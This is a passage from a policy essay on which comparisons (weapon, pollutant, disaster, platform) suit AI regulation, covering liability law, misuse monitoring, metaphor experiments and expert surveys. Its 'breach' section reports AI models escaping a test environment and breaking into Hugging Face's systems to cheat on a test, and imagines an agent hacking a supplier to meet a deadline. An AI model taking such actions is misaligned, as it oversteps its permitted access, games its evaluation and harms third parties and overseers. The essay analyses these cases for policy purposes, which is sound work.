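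They give no probability of extreme harm because they think no reference class fits. Their essay classes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI disastrously acts against its developer's or user's intentions, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research might show the risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved that uncertainty, whereas no measurement could resolve the uncertainty about nuclear war in the next decade.

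AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid seems to support the objection, since astronomers took the 2% chance of impact seriously even with seven years to take measurements. Nobody knows whether researchers will have an answer on misalignment before companies build the systems in question.

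The two sides also want some incompatible policies. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing open models, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if their forecast is wrong.

### A breach that no customer asked for

The platform comparison works least well for dangers that come from what a model can do, regardless of who is using it. Suppose a small firm tells an AI agent to finish a job by Friday, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to get the data it needs. The user meant no harm and may not have known the agent could do this, so the threat of prosecution would not have prevented the break-in. Better work by the developer might have prevented it.

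In a similar case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they did so to cheat on the test. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Others thought this overstated the incident. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security expert Alan Woodward said that the system had not "gone rogue", because it was pursuing its assigned task and cheated to complete it.

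On either account, rules for users would not have prevented the attack, because no customer had asked for it. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a system which pursued its instructions too literally would fail early tests and never receive important responsibilities. The breach complicates that argument because the harm happened during a test.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since partly changed their position. They now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still regard the breach as mainly a security failure that known control methods would have prevented, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also point out that the agents were caught while they were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This is less reassuring about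 later agents, since Kapoor and Narayanan say that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. The AI Futures Project doubts that control is enough without alignment, meaning training that gives an AI the aims its developers intend.

The platform comparison can cover part of the problem if the developer counts as a user of its own model. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents hides the company's responsibility and could hamper the investigations involving a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. An American appeals court took a compatible view in a separate case in August 2026, holding that under federal hacking law it is a person, not an AI agent, who "accesses" a computer. Techdirt observed that the hard part is working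 out which person. That should be fairly easy when a company tests its own model, and much harder when a customer runs an agent that one firm built on another firm's model.

Like the weapon comparison, the breach therefore supports duties on developers before release, including secure testing, but it does not support licensing the letter-writing tool.

### Who pays for what a chatbot writes

Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, forbids treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". As Holmes explains in *Section 230*, the protection does not cover information that the company developed itself. The court in *Zeran v. America Online*, a leading case from 1997, applied the protection even though the victim had complained to the company about the posts. A victim can still sue whoever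 wrote the posts.

A chatbot's output often has no other writer. Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law as a member of Congress, has said it will not protect OpenAI when ChatGPT creates illegal content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The legal scholar Eugene Volokh adds that immunity would leave a person libelled by a chatbot with nobody to sue.

The law is not settled, though. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies this immunity, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. One lawyer told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to extend the protection as far as they could. Immunity is easiest to defend when a chatbot accurately quotes somebody else's web page, and Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that it is hardest to defend when the chatbot made up the false statement itself.

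A weaker form of protection requires a platform to act once it is notified of harmful or illegal material. Under American copyright law, a website that hosts users' files can avoid damages if it promptly removes a pirated film after the owner complains. A 2025 law gives websites 48 hours to remove sexual images after a valid request from the person shown. Notice works for a post that stays online, where people can find and report it, but a chatbot's answer may appear once, to one person who does not know it is wrong. Notice is more useful when an error recurs. If a model repeatedly generates the false claim that a particular man is a murderer, he can complain and the company can block the answer.

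Product liability makes a company pay when a defect in its product injures someone. It suits cases like the one in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, in which a pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. No third party gave the advice. But American product liability mainly covers injury and damage to property, so it would do little for a man whom a model falsely calls a murderer, who would have to rely on ordinary libel law.

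| Rule | A user posts a libel on a website | A chatbot invents a libel | A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Victim can sue the user | Nobody to sue, unless someone repeats it | Nobody to sue |
| Duty after notice | Website pays if it ignores a complaint | Company pays if it is told and the libel recurs | Complaint usually comes too late |
| Product liability | Poor fit | Poor fit | Company pays if a defect caused the injury |

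Even social media companies can no longer count on immunity. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta wants the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform itself. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge refuses it this immunity. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that websites will therefore have to fight long and costly lawsuits. An AI company refused immunity by a federal court in that circuit could face the same expense.

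### Monitoring users

Somebody has to notice misuse before anyone can punish it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who its customers are, keep logs of what they ask and publish reports on the misuse it finds. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked some business customers for identity documents before giving them access to its most advanced models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations. Anthropic said it had closed the accounts and warned the victims. Other companies and the police can learn what to look for from such reports, but each developer decides what to publish.

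Misuse is hard to find because it is rare and looks like ordinary use. Suppose 10 million people use a model and 1,000 of them are criminals (both figures are invented). A filter that flags 99% of the criminals and only 1% of everyone else would flag 990 criminals and almost 100,000 innocent people. Blocking everyone flagged would be unfair, and investigating them all would be expensive. Customer checks can help by separating, say, known security researchers from anonymous users who ask the same questions about software flaws.

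Blocking hinders defenders too. Willison considers the Hugging Face breach the best evidence yet that unequal access to advanced models makes software harder to secure (*OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026).

A duty to act only on known threats can also discourage companies from looking for them. A woman is suing OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. If courts made companies liable only for threats they had noticed, a company that read fewer logs would face fewer claims. A duty to run a reasonable monitoring system would avoid this incentive, but users would lose some privacy.

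None of this works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the developer can't see how people use the model on their own computers or, by default, on rented ones. The developer also can't recall the copies. Anthropic, by contrast, ran its most advanced models itself, so the American government could use export controls to make it withdraw them from the public in June 2026, as Lawfare reports.

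Companies that host open models know which models their customers are running and could work with developers to detect some misuse, though a careful criminal would avoid these companies. Open models are difficult to monitor because people can run them without involving the developer or a hosting company, and many honest users want them for the same reason. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anybody, and researchers can study one without asking the developer's permission.

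### The 2023 definition of a "dual-use foundation model"

American policy briefly combined the platform and weapon comparisons in the term "dual-use foundation model". Part of the definition in President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), describes a large platform. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". NIST, the American standards agency, still lists that wording in its glossary.

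The last condition, which came from thinking about weapons, was that the model performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third does not require a malicious user. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

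Under this definition, a model could be useful to everyone and still be dangerous because of what it could do. Developers then had to tell the government about their training runs, their models' safety test results, and who held the model weights. Ordinary users had no such duties. The size requirement made sense if only large models were dangerous, but it would have missed a small model with the same abilities.

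The definition did not require a model to add anything to existing tools, so a model could qualify even if its marginal risk was close to zero. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the definition in its 2024 report on open weights, but based its recommendations on marginal risk. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

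President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In 2026 he signed another, which covers "frontier models" and again treats advanced AI as potentially dual-use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order expands voluntary government oversight of these models but does not require a licence to release one.

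## Do comparisons change what people want from regulation?

An official would arrive at different rules by reasoning from each of the four comparisons, but the comparisons may not change anyone's mind. Someone who already wants to restrict chips may compare AI to a bomb because the comparison supports that view, and would want the restrictions without it.

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI argues that metaphors do affect policy. He describes five stages at which they can influence a technology:

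- what people invent (Marxist philosophers in the Soviet Union rejected the comparison of people to machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools instead of trying to build thinking machines);
- which effects scholars study (comparing software to legal text drew lawyers into studying code);
- what reaches the political agenda (vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines);
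- which options policymakers consider (early debates about nanotechnology borrowed from asbestos and genetically modified crops);
- how legislators and courts apply the law (artists suing the makers of image generators call the software a collage tool, while its defenders liken it to an inspector who measures pictures).

Internet law has an example of the last stage. In the mid-2000s, American courts tended to treat search engines like newspaper editors. A state cannot make a newspaper print a politician's reply, and in 2007 a federal court in Delaware relied partly on that rule when it refused to make Google run a man's political advertisements. If the judge had thought of Google as a telephone company, which has to carry everyone's calls, the man would have had a better case.

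Still, a judge who already sided with Google would have found the newspaper comparison convenient, so researchers have to assign comparisons at random to learn whether they make any difference.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have tested whether comparisons change what people want done about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do, and coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and reform, such as better schools. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement,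 compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

Changing a single word had nearly the same effect. But thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that used neither word had no effect. The metaphor also had no effect when it appeared in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read next. They reported that the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, about twice the difference between Republicans and other voters.

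A 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, had people choose from a list of measures and again found that the metaphor affected their choices. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce that result in four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also asked people what they wanted before showing them the report. The metaphor had no effect in any experiment. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever word the report used. Each of the first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so Steen and colleagues made the last one large enough to have a good chance.

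The table shows the share of people in each group who favoured enforcement.

| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphors throughout the report | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word in the first sentence | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, synonym task and no metaphor | 235 | 64% | 65% |
| 2011, one word first, people choose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, the same with the word in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |
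| 2014, Steen and colleagues' largest, five measures | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, two measures | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The 2014 row leaves out the people who read that crime was a "problem", of whom 56% favoured enforcement.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch schemes, differently. In 2011, people rated these schemes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. Neighbourhood watch was also the most popular answer in the part of the largest 2014 experiment that Thibodeau and Boroditsky reanalysed. They counted it as reform and combined those data with a new experiment they ran. In the combined data, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement.

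Changing the answer was reasonable, but the evidence for a change is fragile. With 876 people, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six if there were no real effect. The gap is statistically significant in a model that adjusts for age, sex, party and which experiment people took part in, but that model's estimated effect for men is almost zero.

Their other new experiment is better evidence, because it dropped neighbourhood watch and offered only street patrols or school reform. The metaphor changed people's choices by 7.6 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. Party mattered about three times as much as the metaphor, whereas in 2011 they had found that the metaphor mattered more. A metaphor can probably affect which remedy people choose, but by much less than the original 18 points.

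The effect could be larger for AI, since most people have firmer opinions about crime than about AI and may rely more on a comparison when a subject is new to them. It could also be smaller, because "AI is like a nuclear weapon" is openly an argument, and people can reject it if they distrust whoever makes it, whereas few readers of the crime report thought the metaphor had influenced them.

### The comparisons people make themselves

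Most people do not seem to think of AI as any of the hazards experts argue about. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted the answers into twenty groups with software, then refined the groups by hand. The most common comparisons were to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). The least common was to a thief, with 57 answers.

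None of the twenty groups covers weapons, pollutants or natural disasters. A tenth of the answers fitted no group, so a few people may have made those comparisons. The question also asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which encourages answers about machines and minds. If it had asked what could go wrong, more people might have compared AI to a bomb.

Of the four comparison hazards, the platform is closest to what people said, since a search engine, like a platform, is used by many people for their own purposes. But comparisons to search engines became less common over the period, while comparisons to assistants, teachers and friends became more common. This shift could affect views on liability. People who think of a chatbot as a search engine may blame whoever wrote the web page, while those who think of it as an assistant may expect its supplier to answer for its mistakes, as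 an employer does for its staff. Cheng and colleagues did not ask about liability, and their data end before AI agents were in wide use.

Short explanations can change what people think AI is. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions of AI. The two most effective made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think it is conscious. After the test, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed.

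### Effects on concern

A comparison could make people more worried about AI without changing what they want the government to do. *AI Topline 1* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, 48.6% already considered AI very or extremely risky for society.

Campaigners want to know which dangers will move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass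 destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people.

The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risk. They accept that AI might cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. But their method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't measure how much any of them worries people.

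Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey from the same month, gives a different impression of how much extinction matters to people. It asked 2,000 American adults to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, and the highest-rated reasons concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, paid for and published the survey, and the questions may have encouraged such answers. But the two results are compatible, because people who have just read a description of superhuman AI may well agree that extinction is the best reason not to build it and still be more likely to sign a petition about their children.

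Neither study tested a comparison. Warning people that AI could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction is different from suggesting that AI should be regulated like such a weapon.

### Effects on support for regulation

Pollsters regularly compare AI with medicines. The Future of Life Institute found that 73% of Americans wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development of AI, and that about the same share wanted it regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Because all respondents saw the comparison, the survey cannot show whether it increased support for regulation.

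The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes a little closer. The institute, a think tank that studies the risks of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 and asked about federal oversight in eight ways.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
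| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The institute attributes the range in support, from 59% to 78%, to how it framed the questions. But the proposals also differ, and a voter could sensibly want safety tests and oppose national-security tests. The best evidence on the drug comparison comes from the two questions about formal review, which drew 68% support with the comparison and 65% without it. That difference is within the poll's margin of error of 4.2 points, and only the question with the comparison offered an alternative.

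The wording of the options may also have affected the 78% figure, because only the mandatory standards option mentioned catastrophes. It was described as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. The no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity, which is close to what the platform comparison suggests.

Support for regulation is also strong when academics, rather than campaigners, ask the questions. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), two political scientists at Swedish universities, report a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found substantial agreement in all seven countries that AI requires regulation. Because support is already so high, a comparison has limited room to raise it.

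A comparison could still lower support, or raise it where people are undecided. An older American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, described AI to some people as social progress and to others as a Pandora's box. The first group was more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of friendly or menacing robots made no difference by themselves. Because the Pandora's box warning doesn't suggest a particular rule, the experiment shows that a frame can change people's general attitude to AI, but not that it can change which rule they choose.

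### Effects on the choice of instrument

The four officials who read the chemist's report disagreed mainly about which rule to adopt. Researchers have rarely asked the public about that choice.

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. In China the preference for safety was too weak to distinguish from chance.

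The setting affected the other two choices. People had no clear preference between governments and firms for workplace AI, but preferred governments for policing and warfare. They also favoured international rules more strongly for warfare. This fits the idea that people want different institutions when they think of AI as a weapon. But the warfare questions were about military AI, and someone who wants a treaty on armed drones may not want one on chatbots.

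In the closest study to the pollutant comparison, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told 2,142 Americans about either good or bad effects of AI on the environment. The positive message changed how people felt about AI and which policies they favoured, reducing support for regulation and increasing support for subsidies to adopt AI. But the study has a similar limit, because it described AI's literal effects on the environment rather than comparing AI to a pollutant. The two groups also received different information, and people who learn that a technology is cleaner than they thought have a good reason to want less regulation of it.

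The alternatives offered in a question can also greatly affect the answers. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing it with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre with safety, security and other guardrails, 38% chose the identically worded ban. That 19-point drop is more than twice the effect of the metaphor in the 2015 crime experiment. Much of a comparison's influence might therefore come from limiting the options that officials offer. If an official compares AI only to bombs, the public may have to choose between a licence and no regulation. A majority for the licence would not show that people prefer it to a charge on harmful output.

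### An experiment on the four comparisons

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see AI compared to a weapon, a pollutant, a disaster or a platform and then measured which rules they preferred. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, and could use the format of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which people answer questions about AI, read a randomly chosen briefing and answer the questions again.

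An experiment could give everyone the same facts about a model that writes software and letters but also gives useful advice on making toxins. For four groups, the opening sentence would compare the model to an earthquake, a nuclear weapon, pollution or the telephone network, with a different comparison for each group. A fifth group would see no comparison. The comparison should come first because describing crime as a beast had no effect when the metaphor came at the end of the crime report. The fifth group matters because reading about a dangerous model may increase support for control whatever the comparison, as reading about crime did in Steen and colleagues' experiments.

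The researchers would then measure three things separately:

- how worried people are about the model;
- whether they want more regulation than now, less or about the same;
- how they would divide a fixed budget between licensing developers and restricting chips, measuring harm and charging companies for it, prosecuting people who misuse the model, and preparing hospitals and power grids.

The budget is there because people often support every measure if they can. In the seven-country experiment, even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers should also check beforehand which measures people associate with each comparison, and publish their scoring method before collecting any data. That would avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch.

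Fear is harder to rule out as an explanation. A nuclear weapon is more frightening than a telephone network, so fear alone might explain a difference between the groups given those two comparisons. It is more informative to compare the nuclear weapon group with the group given a severe earthquake, because both hazards are terrifying but the weapon suggests controlling the makers while the earthquake suggests strengthening hospitals. If these two groups are equally worried and still divide the budget differently, the comparison has affected their choice of policy.

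To find out why, the researchers could ask participants how many companies can build such a model and who would be to blame for a poisoning. If people in the weapon group want chip controls because they have come to believe that only a few companies can build the model, telling everyone the true number should narrow the gap between the groups. If the gap stays the same, the comparison probably affects their views in some other way.

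An experiment with five groups would need about 660 people in each, or 3,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 7.6 points in the 2015 crime experiment. Testing every pair of groups would take more people. The 2015 experiment had only about 260 people in each group, so it had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found.

People following a public debate usually hear more than one comparison, so a further group could read one politician comparing AI to a nuclear weapon and another comparing it to the telephone network. If the effects cancel out, comparisons will matter less in a parliamentary debate, where both sides speak, than in a briefing that a minister reads alone.

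## What expert surveys say about the assumptions behind each comparison

Since 2023, researchers have surveyed thousands of people who study AI for a living. Unlike most of the public, these experts often have a view on how many companies could build a dangerous model. Their answers can show which of a comparison's assumptions informed people share, though they can't settle whether AI resembles a bomb. The four comparisons differ on how severe the harm would be, how many sources it would have, who is responsible and which measures would work.

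Comparing AI to an earthquake implies rare, very large harm that nobody causes, which leaves governments responsible for preparing. Comparing it to a weapon implies catastrophic harm for which a few makers and their governments are responsible, and regulation that relies on licences and limits on chips.

If AI is like a pollutant, most of its harms should be moderate and nearly certain, and they should come from many sources, each held responsible for its share through mandatory limits, charges and reporting. If AI is like the telephone network, only a few kinds of misuse should cause serious harm, and prosecuting the users responsible should be nearly enough, with some voluntary good practice from the companies.

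### Severity across 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on severity. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in losses or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

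The experts first assumed that governments and organisations would take no new measures against AI risks. On that assumption, the average chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. They then assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
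|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 17–26% | 12% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12–22% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15–28% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12–25% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 9–18% | 5–10% |

The order of the five risks means little, because their averages differ by only 0.05 points and the intervals overlap. The mix of risks is more informative, because no single comparison fits them all. The weapon comparison suits dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, and the pollutant comparison suits false information. None of the four comparisons is much help with the concentration of power. Licensing a handful of companies, the approach that follows from the weapon comparison, could make it worse.

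Two of the high scores support a comparison less than they seem to. Experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic efforts, but they were rating the effects of the electricity and hardware that AI uses. That is literal pollution, so the score isn't evidence about whether false information behaves like a pollutant. Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm. The category of weapons and cyberattacks includes autonomous weapons, and one expert who rated dangerous capabilities counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine. Concern about armed drones doesn't imply that a chatbot should be regulated like plutonium.

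The scale also groups sudden disasters, such as earthquakes, with harms that build up from many small losses, such as pollution, though the two call for different precautions. Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami cost more than $200bn, so they would count as catastrophic. One expert wrote that AI scams had already passed a catastrophic level of $20bn a year, presumably because five such years come to $100bn. Another complained that if a million software engineers on $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would count as "catastrophic" even in a flourishing society.

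Pragmatic efforts reduced the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for the three risks in the table, as well as for environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and it did not fall below 5% for any risk. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks, such as those for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable.

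The survey deliberately left the pragmatic efforts vague, and the experts imagined very different things. One pictured limits on computing power and compulsory tests before release. Another, writing about cyberattacks, expected many to succeed whatever anyone did, and hoped society would get better at recovering, as people in earthquake zones learn to rebuild. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear safety does not cut corners to save money. The lower scores show that experts expect action to help, but not whether they had prevention or preparation in mind.

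### The 3% who name existential risk

A much larger survey seems to point towards the platform comparison. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers which one thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 answered in their own words. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned harmful, careless or excessive use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call "normal technology".

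I think that conclusion goes further than the question allows, because knowing what worries people most doesn't tell us how probable they think other dangers are. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answers were 5% or 10%. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day.

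The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the coders sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, since one answer could receive several codes. That would be level with malicious use, although merging the misuse categories as well would put misuse ahead again.

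Both surveys are consistent with researchers thinking mostly about everyday misuse while also taking catastrophe seriously. An official who relied only on the first survey would leave out the risk of catastrophe. Yet a 5% chance of extinction would dominate almost any calculation under the Hand rule, even if researchers rarely named it as their main worry.

### How many will be able to build frontier AI

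Limits on chips can work for long only if few organisations can build dangerous models. For *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, and of its partner institutes in the spring of 2026. Respondents moved a slider to show how many actors they expected to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, from "two to three actors" at one end to "dozens" at the other. Of about 360 people, 46% leaned towards a few and 54% towards dozens. Only 10% of respondents stayed near the middle.

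The disagreement is probably about cost. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects the best models to keep needing more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects better algorithms or chips to make them smaller and cheaper. If the second group is right, chip controls will not work for long.

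Even the answers of the 46% support chip controls less than they appear to, because the question defined the frontier as whatever is most advanced at the time. Suppose that in 2035 only three companies can build the best model, but fifty can match the best model of 2032. If the older model can already help someone design a pathogen, the difficulty of building the newest one offers little protection. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city. To judge input control, an official needs a forecast of how many people will have a particular dangerous capability, and respondents were not asked for one.

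The 54% who expect frontier AI to spread may think so because they expect governments to let it. Their answers therefore don't prove that controls must fail, either. More than 60% of respondents said nationalising a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI. More than 65% said a major open release would spread it.

Experts also disagree about the controls themselves. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in 2024. The experts generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold for triggering extra safety measures, but disagreed about the role that computing power used in training should play.

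International versions of the weapon comparison assume that there are few developers and that countries can agree on rules and enforce them. More than 80% of CFR respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. The largest group thought a binding agreement, if one came, would result from a deal between the United States and China.

Counting developers may also be the wrong way to count sources of harm. One expert in the Delphi study expected the next five years to bring many narrow AI agents, each pursuing a target such as profit or user engagement and doing small amounts of damage. On that view, loss of control would resemble pollution more than a single escaped superintelligence, and a short list of licensed developers would not help an official find the damage.

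### Who gets hurt and who should act

Saeri and colleagues asked how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each was for dealing with it. On a scale of 1 to 5, users and other affected people had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected people's responsibility scores were mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) scored 4 or 5 for responsibility.

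This is the platform comparison's worst result, because it predicts that users will bear most of the responsibility. Most researchers in the UCL survey disagreed with it too. They worried a great deal about what users do, but two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects.

Some experts in the Delphi study explained their scores with comparisons. One likened a general-purpose model to a knife, and argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would end up selling blunt knives. Another chose social media, and wrote that individuals are responsible for the falsehoods they share, but that the platforms should "bear the brunt" because they are the best place to intervene. Both experts compared AI to a useful product that some people abuse, but they reached opposite conclusions about the maker's responsibility. So comparing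 AI to a platform doesn't by itself lead to user liability. The conclusion depends largely on whether an official is thinking of the websites that Congress protected in 1996 or of social media companies today.

The high score for governments is weaker evidence, since governments have a role under all four comparisons. The study also combined the duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm under "responsibility", which confused some experts. One expert gave regulators a low score for fraud, reasoning that judges are not responsible for crimes.

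The gap between those harmed by AI and those who should prevent the harm fits the pollutant comparison because it resembles an externality, but Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation, medicines and nuclear power have the same gap. Passengers die in air crashes that engineers and regulators are supposed to prevent. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability narrow the gap in those industries, and AI has few equivalents so far. The result therefore supports regulating developers but doesn't show which industry's rules to copy.

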